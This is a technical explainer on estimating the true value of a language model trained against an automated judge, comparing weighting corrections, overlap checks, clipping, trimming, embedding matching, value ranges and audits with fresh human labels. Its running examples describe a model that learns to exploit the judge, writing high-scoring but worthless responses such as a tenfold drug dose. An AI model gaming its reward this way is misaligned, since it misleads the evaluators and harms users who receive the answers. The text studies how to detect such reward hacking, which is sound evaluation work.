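By construction, α is 0.9. Target-typicality coverage estimates β, the share of logged responses that fall in T. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on weighted logs when this coverage is below 0.70.

The exploit example passes. T leaves out at most 10% of the new model's responses. Even if all of those are ordinary answers, which make up 40% of its output, T leaves out at most a quarter of the ordinary answers. The logged responses are all ordinary answers, in the same proportions as the new model's ordinary answers, so the coverage is at least 0.75, apart from a sampling error of about 0.004.

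The worst case is also the likely one, because a model that has learned an exploit tends to repeat it with little variation. The exploits then have low surprisal, and the exclusions fall on ordinary answers. By the same argument, the coverage is at least 0.70 for any exploit share up to two thirds. It drops to zero when more than 90% of the new model's answers are exploits and all of them have lower surprisal than the ordinary answers. The measure can therefore detect a complete collapse into exploits but not the partial collapse in the example.

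A check that measures how many logged responses are typical of the new model fails here because the correction needs the log to contain the kinds of response the new model writes. All the ordinary answers in the log could be typical of the new model even if most of what it writes is missing from the log.

The bound remains valid for this larger T. If all the exploits are in T and its coverage is 0.75, the term 1 + χ² is about 333,000, and the bound is again 6 times σ. But the team can't detect that mismatch from a log without exploits, so it has to look for it another way.

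Landesberg and Narayan compare the judge's scores on fresh and logged responses using the Bhattacharyya affinity. For each score, they multiply the share of fresh responses by the share of logged ones and take the square root, then add up the results. The affinity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no scores in common. Landesberg and Narayan require at least 0.85. If only exploits score 1, the affinity in the example is √0.4, or 0.63, so the log fails this check, as it should. They also raise a flag if more than 5% of the new model's scores are outside the range of the labelled ones, and here 60% would be.

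Both checks suit this problem better than the effective sample size, because training against a judge tends to favour exploits that outscore ordinary answers. The checks are much weaker when many ordinary answers get the top score. Suppose the judge only passes or fails answers, and passes 70% of ordinary ones. The new model's pass rate is then 88%, compared with 70% for the old model. The affinity is √(0.88 × 0.7) + √(0.12 × 0.3), or 0.97, and no score is out of range.

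Xiang and colleagues compare the texts themselves by representing each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. For each new response, they divide the distance to the nearest logged response by the distance to the nearest other new response. A ratio near 1 suggests good coverage. The ratios were near 1 in one of their two datasets and almost 6 in the other. In the exploit example, 60% of the ratios would be large if exploits looked quite different from ordinary answers, but the ratios might look normal if an exploit were an ordinary-looking answer with one false claim.

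### Is poor overlap a sign of exploitation?

Overlap is often poor even without exploitation, especially in long text. Suppose an answer has 1,000 places where a model can choose between two equally good wordings, and is otherwise fixed. The old model picks each wording half the time, and the new model picks the first one 60% of the time. Every answer has the same true reward and the judge is always right, so both the direct method and the doubly robust estimate are correct.

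The diagnostics for this harmless change are still terrible. The KL divergence is 20 nats. Each of the old model's answers uses the first wording about 500 times, and the highest count in a log of 10,000 answers is typically around 561. The new model uses it about 600 times per answer, and only 0.6% of its answers use it 561 times or fewer. The average weight in a typical log is therefore about 0.006, and the effective sample size is only a handful of labels. The target-typicality coverage is practically zero, because 90% of the new model's answers use the first wording at least 580 times, and the old model reaches that count less than once in a million answers.

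On all three measures, a policy with a harmless change in wording looks much worse than the policy that writes exploits 60% of the time. A team that treated a low average weight as a sign of exploitation would wrongly conclude that the harmless policy exploits the judge more.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern in a simulation with random sequences of 25 to 400 tokens and exact weights. For the two larger of the three policy shifts, target-typicality coverage fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400. The direct method's error stayed at about 0.01 at every length, so the estimate needed hardly any correction even when coverage was near zero. They also argue, in a proof sketch, that coverage must fall exponentially with length whenever the two models differ by a fixed KL divergence per token.

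That result has exceptions. If the new model writes more varied text than the old one, coverage can be high enough to pass even when overlap is poor for nearly all responses. This happens if the two models in the wording example are swapped, so that the old one prefers the first wording and the new one has no preference. Every answer is then equally probable under the new model, so all the logged answers count as typical and coverage is 100%, but the average weight is about as low as before.

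A low average weight also doesn't show whether the missing responses are good or bad. Suppose the response that the old model wrote once in a million times is a brilliant solution instead of an exploit. People would rate it 1, the judge gives it 1, and the new model has learned to produce it 60% of the time. The new model's true value is then 0.88, and the direct method is correct. In 99% of cases, the log would be identical to one from the exploit example, including the labels, weights and judge scores. The scores of the fresh responses would also be the same. A test based on these figures that falsely flagged 5% of logs when the response was a brilliant solution could therefore detect the exploit in at most about 6% of logs.

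*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that when the old policy can never take an action that the new one takes, the logs aren't enough to determine that action's contribution without further assumptions. The old model can write the exploit, but with 10,000 labels we nearly always face the same problem in practice.

The log shows only that the new model's value is between 0.28 and 0.88. The weighted human labels contribute 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the 60% of responses missing from the log could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The doubly robust estimate is at the top of this range because the judge gives the missing responses the highest possible score. The estimate from weighted human labels alone is at the bottom, which is correct here only because exploits are worth 0. If the rating scale ran from 1 to 2 instead, that estimate would be 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68, while the true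 value would be 1.28.

In the wording example, where the average weight is 0.006, the same reasoning gives a range that covers nearly the whole scale, so the team should withhold judgement on the new model's quality, even though the judge's estimate happens to be correct here.

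## Do clipped or normalized weights solve the problem?

Clipping or normalizing the weights stops a few very large ones from ruining the estimate, but mostly by removing the correction for responses that training against the judge has made common.

*From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) lists clipping and normalization among the usual remedies for unstable weights, and *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) traces clipping to a 2008 paper by Ionides. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap c with c. With a cap of 100 and 10,000 logged labels, no single response can move the estimate by more than a hundredth of that response's residual.

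The general formula for the bias from wrong weights shows what this costs. With min(w, c) in place of w, it becomes

bias = E_π0[(w − c)₊·e],

where (w − c)₊ is the amount by which a weight exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. Since w = π/π0, the bias also equals E_π[(1 − c/w)₊·e], an average over the new model's responses in which each judge error counts in proportion to how much of its weight the cap removed. As c falls to zero, that proportion rises to 1 for every response, and the bias becomes E_π[e], the full error of the direct method. At any cap in between, the correction survives where the two models behave alike and shrinks where the new model writes something far more often than the old one did. After training against the judge, that is where its overrating is concentrated.

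In the earlier example, 1% of the old model's answers were exploits, and a lower β allowed the new model to produce more of them. A cap of 10 gives these average estimates:

| β | Weight of an exploit | Judge alone | Clipped at 10 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.614 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.549 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.254 |

The cap doesn't affect the first policy, so its estimate is right. The other two get the same correction of −0.08, and the clipped estimate ranks the three policies in reverse order. The clipped estimate also looks precise, because with 1,000 labels the standard error for the third policy is only 0.025. Without the cap, that standard error is 0.22, but the estimate would still rank the worst policy last in about 97% of logs.

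A better choice of cap hardly helps. Suppose that the judge is wrong only about exploits, that every exploit has weight W, and that a log contains m exploits on average. The cap with the smallest mean squared error is then about W·m/(m + 1), and the resulting root-mean-square error is about the direct method's error divided by √(m + 1). For the last policy, where m is 10, the best cap is 81, and it lowers the root-mean-square error only from 0.22 to 0.21. In the rare-exploit example, where m is 0.01, the best cap lowers it from 6 to just under 0.6, which is about the same as the direct method's error. A lower cap can also leave the analyst with no reason to suspect a fault. With a cap of 100, the rare log whose estimate was −59 gives 0.87 instead.

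Clipping leaves some of the judge's error in the estimate. In the Gaussian model, the share left is Φ(λ/2 − (ln c)/λ), which is also the share of the new model's responses with weights above the cap c. The table compares this with the share that an unclipped correction leaves when it uses a typical log of 10,000 labels.

| KL (nats) | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 | No cap, typical log |
|---|---|---|---|
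| 0.5 | 4% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 44% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 35% |
| 10 | 96% | 89% | 81% |

At 10 nats, the correction from a typical log is already small, so clipping can remove little of it. A tight cap on the weights does more damage at 2 nats, where the unclipped correction would have worked.

A team that clips the weights can at least bound the bias. If scores and ratings lie between 0 and 1, no judge error exceeds 1 in size, so the bias is at most E_π0[(w − c)₊]. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound of this form. A team can calculate the bound from fresh responses without human labels. For the last policy in the first table, the bound is 0.79, so a reported value of 0.887 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.10.

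### Switching and shrinkage

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2017) proposes an estimator called SWITCH, which uses weighted labels where weights are below a threshold τ and the reward model alone where they are above it. In the doubly robust version, the bias is the sum of π·e over the responses above the threshold. Capping weights at 10 keeps about 11% of the correction for an exploit of weight 89, but switching at 10 keeps none of it, so the estimate for the last policy returns to 0.967.

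Wang and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the reward model is as wrong as it can be on every response above the threshold. In the rare-exploit example, if the log contains one exploit, the unclipped estimate has an estimated variance of about 3,600, while the bound on the squared bias from switching is only 0.36. The procedure therefore switches and gives an estimate of 0.88. If the log contains no exploit, every residual is zero, so the estimated variance is the same at every threshold and switching has no benefit. The doubly robust estimate is 0.88 even without switching. The bias bound of 0.6 warns of a possible error only when the log contains the exploit.

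Less cautious tuning rules rely on the reward model even more. Wang and colleagues found that one earlier method, MAGIC, tended to revert to the direct method because it underestimated the bias.

They also prove that when prompts rarely repeat and the log is large enough, no estimator can improve on the doubly robust one by more than a constant factor in the worst case, unless a reliable reward model is available. SWITCH beat the doubly robust estimate overall on ten classification datasets, but the target policy there was an ordinary classifier trained on the correct labels, so nothing had pushed it towards the reward model's errors.

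Su and colleagues ask which replacement weights minimise a bound on the mean squared error. If they assume nothing about the reward model except that its scores lie between 0 and 1, the answer is clipping. If they use a bound that tightens as the reward model improves, the answer is

ŵ = λw/(w² + λ),

where the constant λ (unrelated to the λ of the Gaussian model) controls the amount of shrinkage. They call this version optimistic. At λ = 100 it turns a weight of 10 into 5, a weight of 89 into 1.1 and a weight of 600,000 into less than 0.0002. Beyond a certain point, then, the further the new model has moved towards a response, the less correction that response gets. The estimate for the last policy would be 0.958. Su and colleagues tested their estimators under 108 conditions built from nine datasets and usually beat the existing methods, so shrinkage is a sensible default when the reward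 model's errors have no particular connection to the policy.

Some bias may be worth accepting because noise can also mislead a team. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, give an example in which a learner that maximises an unclipped estimate picks the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time, because the worse one's estimate is noisier. They derive a formula for a threshold on the inverse logging probability and drop the correction above it. In an insurance application, policies trained this way earned a higher expected profit than the alternatives. They describe the added bias as small, and it may well have been in that application. However, for every treatment above the threshold, a learner that maximises this estimate is optimising against the reward model alone, which is how a language model learns to exploit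 it.

### Self-normalization

Dividing the weights by their average turns the residual term into Σw·(r − r̂)/Σw, a weighted average of the residuals, so it can't be larger in magnitude than the largest residual. In the rare log with one exploit, the correction is −0.99 instead of −60, and the estimate is −0.11 instead of −59.

Normalizing the weights also removes errors that all responses share. Suppose the judge overrated every response by exactly 0.1, including the 60% of the new model's output that is missing from the typical log. The logged weights are all 0.4, so the ordinary correction would remove only 0.04 of the error, while the normalized one would remove all of it. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (2017) describes normalized weighting as an interpolation between a plain average of the log and ordinary importance weighting. This log is at the plain-average end,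 because dividing weights of 0.4 by their average makes them all 1. The doubly robust estimate then becomes prediction-powered inference.

But the average weight of 0.4 showed that most of the new model's output was missing from the log. Dividing by that average amounts to assuming that the missing responses resemble the logged ones. The estimate that uses only weighted human labels then rises from 0.28, the true value, to 0.70, the average rating of ordinary answers. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.88 because every residual in the log is zero.

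Some teams clip the weights and then normalize them. For the policy at β = 0.05 with a cap of 10, the clipped weights average 0.21, and dividing by that average enlarges the correction from −0.08 to −0.38. The estimate falls from 0.887 to 0.58, which is closer to the true value but still more than twice as large. Normalizing also makes the weights average 1, which hides the shortfall of 0.79 that the team could have used to judge how wrong the clipped estimate might be.

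*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* found self-normalization more effective in practice than clipping, and recommends rejecting an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. The log without exploits would pass this test because its effective sample size is 100%, and rescaling the weights doesn't change that.

Training or selecting policies by a self-normalized estimate can favor policies whose responses are missing from the log. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that, when the logging policy covers only a limited range, a learner can raise the estimate by moving probability out of that range, which shrinks the denominator. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) gives an example in which the estimate is 1 although the best achievable value is 0. The same mechanism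 appears in a log of two prompts if the old model's response was worth 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A new model that repeats the first response but writes a different second one has weights proportional to 1 and 0. Its normalized estimate from human labels is therefore 1, whatever it wrote on the second prompt.

### Trimming

Trimming discards observations with extreme weights instead of reducing the weights, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it is safe. Both concern treatment effects, but the methods carry over if we treat a prompt as a person, a response as the treatment, and the judge as a regression that predicts outcomes. The propensity score is the chance that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment.

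In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) simulated studies of 500 people with six characteristics that affected both the treatment they received and their outcome. The treatment raised everyone's outcome by 1. To worsen the overlap, they tripled the influence of the characteristics on treatment, which put 36% of propensity scores outside 0.05 to 0.95. They then made the outcome regression wrong by replacing one characteristic with its square, and kept the propensity model correct. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 10,000 simulated studies in which about 40% of people received the treatment.

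| Estimate | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression (the direct method) | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Doubly robust | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| Doubly robust, trimmed at 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With good overlap, correct propensities compensated for the wrong regression, as the theory predicts. With poor overlap, the doubly robust estimate had about twice the error of the regression alone. The regression's error was nearly all bias (−1.08), while the doubly robust estimate had a bias of only −0.07 but was very noisy. When the regression instead left out two characteristics, the doubly robust estimate was still worse, but by a smaller margin (1.17 against 0.95). Trimming people whose propensity was below 0.05 or above 0.95 nearly eliminated the problem, and Yang and colleagues recommend trimming or other methods that concentrate on people with adequate overlap.

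Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary trimming in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*. They simulated 10,000 people observed before and after a treatment that had no effect, again with correct propensities and a wrong outcome regression. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93.8% of the time without trimming, 71.1% with a threshold of 0.05, and 33.8% with a threshold of 0.10. Trimming did not cause this loss of coverage when the regression was right and the propensities were wrong. A trimmed estimate therefore depends on the regression being right, so it is no longer doubly robust.

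The treatment effect is constant in both simulations, so varying effects can't explain the disagreement. The results differ because the trimming removes different things. Yang and colleagues remove people with extreme propensities from the target population. Since the effect is 1 for everyone, it is also 1 for those who remain, so trimming doesn't change the value being estimated. Ma and colleagues keep the original target population and drop only the comparison residuals with extreme weights. The regression still predicts outcomes for the people those residuals represented, but nothing corrects its errors for them.

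Neither kind of trimming works on exploits. The policy at β = 0.05 has a true value of 0.254. If we trim every response with a weight above 10, dropping only the residuals gives an estimate of 0.967, the same as switching. Dropping the responses from the evaluation as well gives 0.70, which is correct only for the 11% of the policy's responses that remain. This second kind of trimming was harmless in the simulation because the people it removed would have had the same treatment effect as everyone else, but here it removes the responses whose quality differs most from the rest. Even in medicine, a constant treatment effect is a simplifying assumption. When Yang and colleagues compared two operations for uterine fibroids in 1,060 patients, trimming at 0.10 changed the estimated difference in quality of life from 4.93 to 3.73, and they suggest that the effect may vary substantially between groups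 of patients.

Ma and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the original target. Let a be the chance that a person with given characteristics is in the comparison group. The correction divides comparison residuals by a, so it is unstable when a is near zero. If people outside the comparison group count as zero, the average residual at a given a also shrinks to zero as a does, because hardly anyone with those characteristics is in the group. The ratio of the average residual to a then approaches a finite limit, which is the slope of the average residual at a = 0. The method estimates this slope by fitting a cubic polynomial to the average residual as a function of a, then multiplies it by the share of people below the trimming threshold. This product replaces the contribution that trimming removed. In the simulation, this brought coverage back to about 95%.

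In a study of retirement accounts, two observations with weights of about 31 and 98 were enough to produce an ordinary doubly robust estimate that participating reduced a household's financial assets by $13,042. With trimming and the repair, the estimate was a gain of $8,864, in line with earlier research. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in precision to the trimming. Someone evaluating a new language model has no earlier research to check the estimate against, and the few logged responses with huge weights may be the only evidence of what the model has learned to do.

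The repair depends on the average residual changing smoothly as overlap disappears. Something similar holds in the Gaussian model, where the average judge error is linear in the log of the weight, so a line fitted to ordinary logged responses would give the whole correction even at 10 nats. This pattern breaks in the rare-exploit example, where the judge error is zero on every response in a typical log and 1 on the exploits. Any curve fitted to that log would predict zero error on the exploits. Ma and colleagues advise plotting the estimate against the trimming threshold and treating instability as a warning, but with this log the estimate would be 0.88 at every threshold, so the plot would show no instability.

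In *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026) extrapolate differently. They estimate the effect several times, each time giving less influence to people with extreme propensities, then fit a polynomial to the results and extend it back to the point where everyone counts equally. They say that this is still extrapolation, and that recovering the original quantity requires information about the regions where the data are thin.

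## What can restore the correction?

The most dependable repair is to have people rate some of the new model's responses. The other repairs don't need these ratings, but each either relies on an assumption that an exploit can break or leaves the new model's value uncertain.

The table shows four repairs applied to the rare-exploit example, where the old model writes an exploit in one of every million responses and the new model writes one in 60% of responses. The judge alone gives an estimate of 0.88, but the true value is 0.28.

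| Repair | Human labels | What it relies on | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the new model's responses | 100 from the new model | Raters who recognise an exploit | 0.28 ± 0.10 |
| Match old labels to new responses by meaning | 10,000 from the old model | Similar judge errors on similar texts | 0.88 |
| Report a range | 10,000 from the old model | The limits of the rating scale | 0.28 to 0.88 |
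| Refresh the log halfway through training | 10,000 from the halfway model | A halfway model that already writes some exploits | 0.28 ± 0.34 |

### Rating the new model's own responses

When the labelled responses come from the new model, every weight is 1 and the residual term becomes a plain average. The method is then prediction-powered inference, without the bias caused by using the old model's labels. The team doesn't need overlap or token probabilities.

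In the rare-exploit example, the residual is −1 on 60% of the new model's responses and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. With labels on 100 of these responses, the correction of −0.6 has a standard error of 0.049. The old log would need a million labels to contain one exploit on average, and about 150 million to match this precision.

The judge makes this estimate worse. If every ordinary answer is worth 0.7, the plain average of the same 100 ratings has a standard error of only 0.034. The judge gives its highest scores to the worst responses, so combining its scores with the ratings adds noise. Refitting the judge to the new labels could make it useful again, because it would then predict a reward of 0 for responses it used to score 1, but the team would need to cross-fit it.

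Landesberg and Narayan use labels of this kind in a test that this section calls the residual audit. They first use labelled responses from the old model to fit a calibration function, f, which converts judge scores into predicted ratings. For each new model, they recommend labelling 50 to 200 responses, averaging r − f, and testing whether that average differs from zero. If it doesn't, the team keeps using f. If it does, the team either refits f with labels from the new model or declines to report an absolute value for that model.

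In the rare-exploit example, the old labels show only that a score of 0.7 means a reward of 0.7. The basic version of f is an isotonic regression, a fitted curve that never decreases and stays flat beyond the range of its data, so it would also assign exploits a reward of 0.7. The calibrated estimate would then be 0.70. An audit with 100 labels would find an average residual of about −0.42, twelve standard errors below zero.

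The audit can also find errors that nobody trained into the model. Landesberg and Narayan found that when GPT-4o mini graded its own answers to programming problems, its calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average. They advise against ever letting a model judge itself without an audit.

A judge can pass the audit and still be wrong. Suppose exploits make up 5% of the new model's output, so the judge's estimate is 0.05 too high. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit of 100 labels detects the bias only if it includes at least four exploits, so it would miss the bias about a quarter of the time. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies at once and used a stricter level of 1.25% for each. At that level, the same audit would miss the bias more than half the time.

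Adding the average residual to the estimate, whatever the test result, avoids this problem. The main estimator in their procedure has this form, and it removes the bias if its labelled responses come from the new model. After a failed audit, however, they prefer a refit to a simple shift, because a shift corrects only the mean. That is a good reason to refit if a team also wants accurate scores for single responses, but a shift is enough for estimating V, which is a mean.

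The labels are expensive mainly because every new model needs its own set. If a clinician takes ten minutes to rate a response, 100 labels take about 17 hours for each model. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, where a language model supplied the labels, the audits and related checks added 10% to 20% to the initial cost.

### What a hundred labels can miss

Human raters can fall for the same exploits as the judge. If raters gave each exploit 0.8 when a careful expert would give it 0, the corrected estimate would converge to 0.76. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the labels reflect what matters to the people the system affects.

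Detecting rare failures takes more labels. If one response in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, such failures lower the average by at most 0.001, so V is the wrong measure for catching them, even though its estimate stays accurate.

Choosing which responses to label can help, as long as the team knows each response's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. Suppose exploits are 1% of the new model's output and all fall among the 5% of responses with the highest judge scores, and the other responses in that group are good. With 100 labels chosen at random, the correction of −0.01 has a standard error of 0.01. With only 50 labels, all from the top 5%, the standard error of that group's contribution is 0.003, and the other 50 labels can be used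 to check the rest of the output. This design is more useful when the model has been trained against the judge, because such training tends to produce exploits with high scores.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. If the judge overrates half of the new model's responses by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1, its average error is zero and the policy passes. But if further training raises the share of overrated responses to 80%, the average error becomes 0.06. Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the responses into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. This would reveal the problem if the two halves have different scores.

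The team can't use labels from one round of training to certify the policy from the next. Suppose it uses its 100 labels to train the judge to recognize the exploit, then trains a new policy against the improved judge. The labels come from the old policy, and the new one may have found an exploit that they don't contain. The new policy also depends on those labels through the judge, so they are no longer an independent sample. The team therefore needs fresh labels after each round, or at least for the model that it intends to release.

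Choosing among many candidates creates a milder form of the same problem. If a team evaluates ten equally good models with a standard error of 0.05 each and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.08 too high on average. A second sample of labels for the chosen model removes this bias.

Some policies are also unsafe to run. A team can usually generate text and show it only to paid raters, but that doesn't work if the true reward is whether a patient recovers, or if the model acts by moving money or changing files. In these cases, the team may have to learn what it can from old labels before running the new policy.

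### Matching responses by meaning

Xiang and colleagues designed OTROPE for teams that have only old labels and no token probabilities. It keeps the residual term but replaces π/π0 with weights that depend on how similar the old and new responses are in meaning. It works as follows:

1. A separate network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
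2. The program computes the distance between every labelled old response and every new response.
3. It treats each of the N new responses as a customer who needs 1/N of a unit of some material, and the old responses as suppliers. It then finds the delivery plan that minimises the total of amount times distance.
4. The weight of an old response is the amount that it supplies.
5. The program multiplies each old residual by its weight and adds the total to the average judge score.

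Problems of this type, in which something has to move from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost, belong to a field called optimal transport. Usually each supplier has a fixed stock. Here the program chooses the stocks too, so the cheapest plan is for each new response to take its whole share from the nearest labelled one. The weight of an old response is then simply the share of new responses that have it as their nearest neighbour. (Xiang and colleagues also apply some smoothing, which makes the matching less exact but faster to compute.)

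The method works in the padding example if the embedding separates brief answers from padded ones. Four fifths of the new answers are padded, and their nearest neighbours are padded too, so the padded old answers get a total weight of 0.8. Their residual is −0.3, so the correction is −0.24, the same as with the true importance weights. The weights always sum to 1, so a single response can't produce an estimate like −59.

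The method relies on the judge making similar errors on similar texts. Xiang and colleagues assume that the residual depends only on the embedding, and that for some constant L it differs by no more than L times the distance between any two responses. (A function with this property is called Lipschitz.) Each new response borrows its neighbour's residual, so the error in the correction is at most

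L × the average distance from a new response to its match,

apart from noise in the ratings and the fresh sample. They also assume that the old model's responses cover every region of the embedding space that the new model uses. This is weaker than requiring the old model to write the same texts, since a paraphrase is enough.

An exploit that barely changes the embedding breaks the first assumption. Suppose an ordinary answer recommends the right dose of a drug, and the exploit is the same answer with ten times the dose. The judge scores the exploit 1, but its true reward is 0. If the two answers are 0.01 apart in the embedding, the residual changes by 1 over that distance, so L must be at least 100. If new responses are typically 0.05 from their matches, the bound on the error is then 5, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. If the embedding maps both answers to the same point, no value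 of L is large enough.

In the rare-exploit example, a typical log contains no exploits, so the method assigns every new exploit an ordinary answer's residual of zero, and the estimate stays at 0.88. The distances would look normal if the exploits resembled ordinary answers, and the average weight can't reveal the problem because the method fixes it in advance. An exploit that looked different would break the second assumption instead, but the large distances would then give a warning.

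Xiang and colleagues also prove a form of double robustness: the estimate converges to V even with poor weights if the judge's largest error over all possible responses shrinks to zero. An exploited judge fails this condition because a single kind of badly overrated response keeps the largest error high. So an exploit that resembles ordinary answers can make both halves of the guarantee fail.

The choice of embedding therefore matters a great deal. In the simulation, Xiang and colleagues used an embedding that consisted of the two quantities the residual depended on. The residual was a linear function of this embedding, so the smoothness assumption held by construction. On real text, nobody knows which features the residual depends on. Xiang and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding and reduced it by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most.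 They warn that this can lose fine detail, which could include a single changed number in a long answer.

Keeping more dimensions also increases the number of labels needed. The part of the error that depends on the old labels shrinks like n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of those labels and d₀ is roughly the number of dimensions the embedded responses occupy. Halving this error takes four times as many labels when d₀ = 2, and 1,024 times as many when d₀ = 10.

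OTROPE had the smallest error in all eight main comparisons on human preference data. But the target responses came from commercial models and people, and nothing indicates that they had been optimised against the small judges in the study. The results therefore support matching by meaning when models differ in ordinary ways, but do not show how well it works on a policy that has learned to exploit the judge.

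### Reporting a range

A team that can't obtain new labels can still work out how much the missing labels could matter. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part they can estimate from the log and a part they can't. They estimate the first part with weighted labels or a doubly robust estimator. For the second part, they report the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and a stated assumption.

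The weakest assumption is that rewards lie between known limits. In the rare-exploit example, this gives the earlier range of 0.28 to 0.88. An exploit can't invalidate this range because the limits on the missing portion don't depend on the judge. The range includes the old model's value of 0.70, so the data give no reason to prefer the new model, although the judge's estimate would have led the team to adopt it.

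Khan and colleagues define the missing part as the cases where the old policy had zero probability of taking the action. The old model writes an exploit with probability one in a million, so strictly the exploits count as covered. For a finite log, the team would also have to treat responses with extremely large weights as missing, such as those with weights above the number of logged labels. It can measure their share from fresh responses scored under both models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the width of the range equals that share. For long answers the share is often close to 1, even after a harmless change in wording.

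To narrow the range, Khan and colleagues assume that the average reward changes smoothly, differing between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. Under this assumption, if a labelled point has an estimated reward of μ, the reward at distance d from it lies between μ − L·d and μ + L·d. Every labelled point gives such limits, and the tightest apply.

They first write this as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which every point constrains every other. But unlabelled points never tighten each other's limits, because a limit that passes from a labelled point through one unlabelled point to another covers at least as much distance as the direct route. The program therefore has a simple solution that a computer can find quickly without a general-purpose solver.

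Their version compares the same action across different people or cases and allows only a limited number of actions. A language model seldom writes exactly the same response to two prompts, so a team would have to measure distances between pairs of prompts and responses, as OTROPE does. The table below shows this calculation for the rare-exploit example, assuming each exploit is 0.2 from the nearest labelled answer and every labelled answer has a reward of 0.7.

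| L | Possible reward of an exploit | Range for the new model's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| 3.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.28 to 0.88 |

The range includes the true value, 0.28, only when L is at least 3.5, and at that point the assumption no longer narrows the range. Exploits have the lowest possible reward, so any assumption that raises the bottom of the range excludes the true value. The team can't use the log to choose L either, because its labelled answers are all worth 0.7. That suggests an L of zero, which would reduce the range to the single value 0.70.

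Khan and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance measure, and varying L to show how the conclusion depends on it. This makes the assumption visible, whereas OTROPE gives one number and leaves L unstated. Their choice to apply smoothness to the true reward instead of the judge's error also matters. With L = 1, applying it to the error would put the value between 0.76 and 0.88, which is even further from the truth, because the calculation would start from the judge's inflated scores.

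They also discuss assuming that the reward rises steadily with some measured quantity. Someone evaluating a language model might choose the judge's score, since better responses normally score higher. In the example, exploits would then be worth at least 0.7, and the range would be 0.70 to 0.88. The new model would look at least as good as the old one, because the assumption rules out the failure that training against the judge produces.

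### Keeping the policy within reach of the log

A team can also keep the new model close to its labelled data, for example by collecting new labels during training. In the Gaussian model, the policy trained at β = 0.25 is 10 nats from the starting model but only 2.5 nats from the policy trained at β = 0.5. A typical log of 10,000 labels from the starting model recovers 19% of the correction, while the same number of labels from the β = 0.5 policy recovers about 92%.

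The halfway log also helps in the rare-exploit example. If training follows the optimal policies as 1/β rises steadily, the model writes exploits about 0.12% of the time at the halfway point. A log of 10,000 responses from that model would contain about 12 exploits, each with a weight of about 490. The correction would be −0.6 with a standard error of 0.17. With only 1,000 labels, though, the log would contain about one exploit, and nearly a third of such logs would contain none.

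This takes far more labels than rating 100 responses from the final model. It makes sense mainly when labels accumulate automatically, for example from outcomes for the current model's users, and the team needs an estimate before anyone uses the next model.

*Retraining the judge with old labels.* *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weights to improve the judge, here a reward model, instead of the final estimate. A reward model with limited capacity fits common responses best and may fit rare ones poorly, but some rare responses become common as the policy changes. The method trains the policy for a while, reweights the original labeled responses to resemble the current policy's output, retrains the reward model on them and repeats. In the earlier example where 1% of the old model's answers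 were exploits, the judge could learn from those few cases once they were given more weight. In the rare-exploit example, a typical log would contain no exploits to reweight.

Each of Ackermann and colleagues' labels compares two responses, so its weight is the product of two importance weights, and the KL divergence is twice that for single responses. If a policy is 5 nats from the old one, the exp(KL) rule requires about 150 single responses but about 22,000 pairs. For their language-model experiments, they therefore capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. After this, no pair has a weight above 1.003, and a pair that has become less likely by 100 nats still has a weight of 0.90.

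The experiments used a strong reward model in place of people, both to label about 278,000 pairs and to judge whether a trained model's response beat a reference response. On a summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning won 62.9% of comparisons, averaged over three runs. The new method won 71.4% with two stages of training and 73.6% with three. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with larger models, though by a smaller margin on a chatbot task. It needed no new labels, but total training time rose from 549 to 653 minutes.

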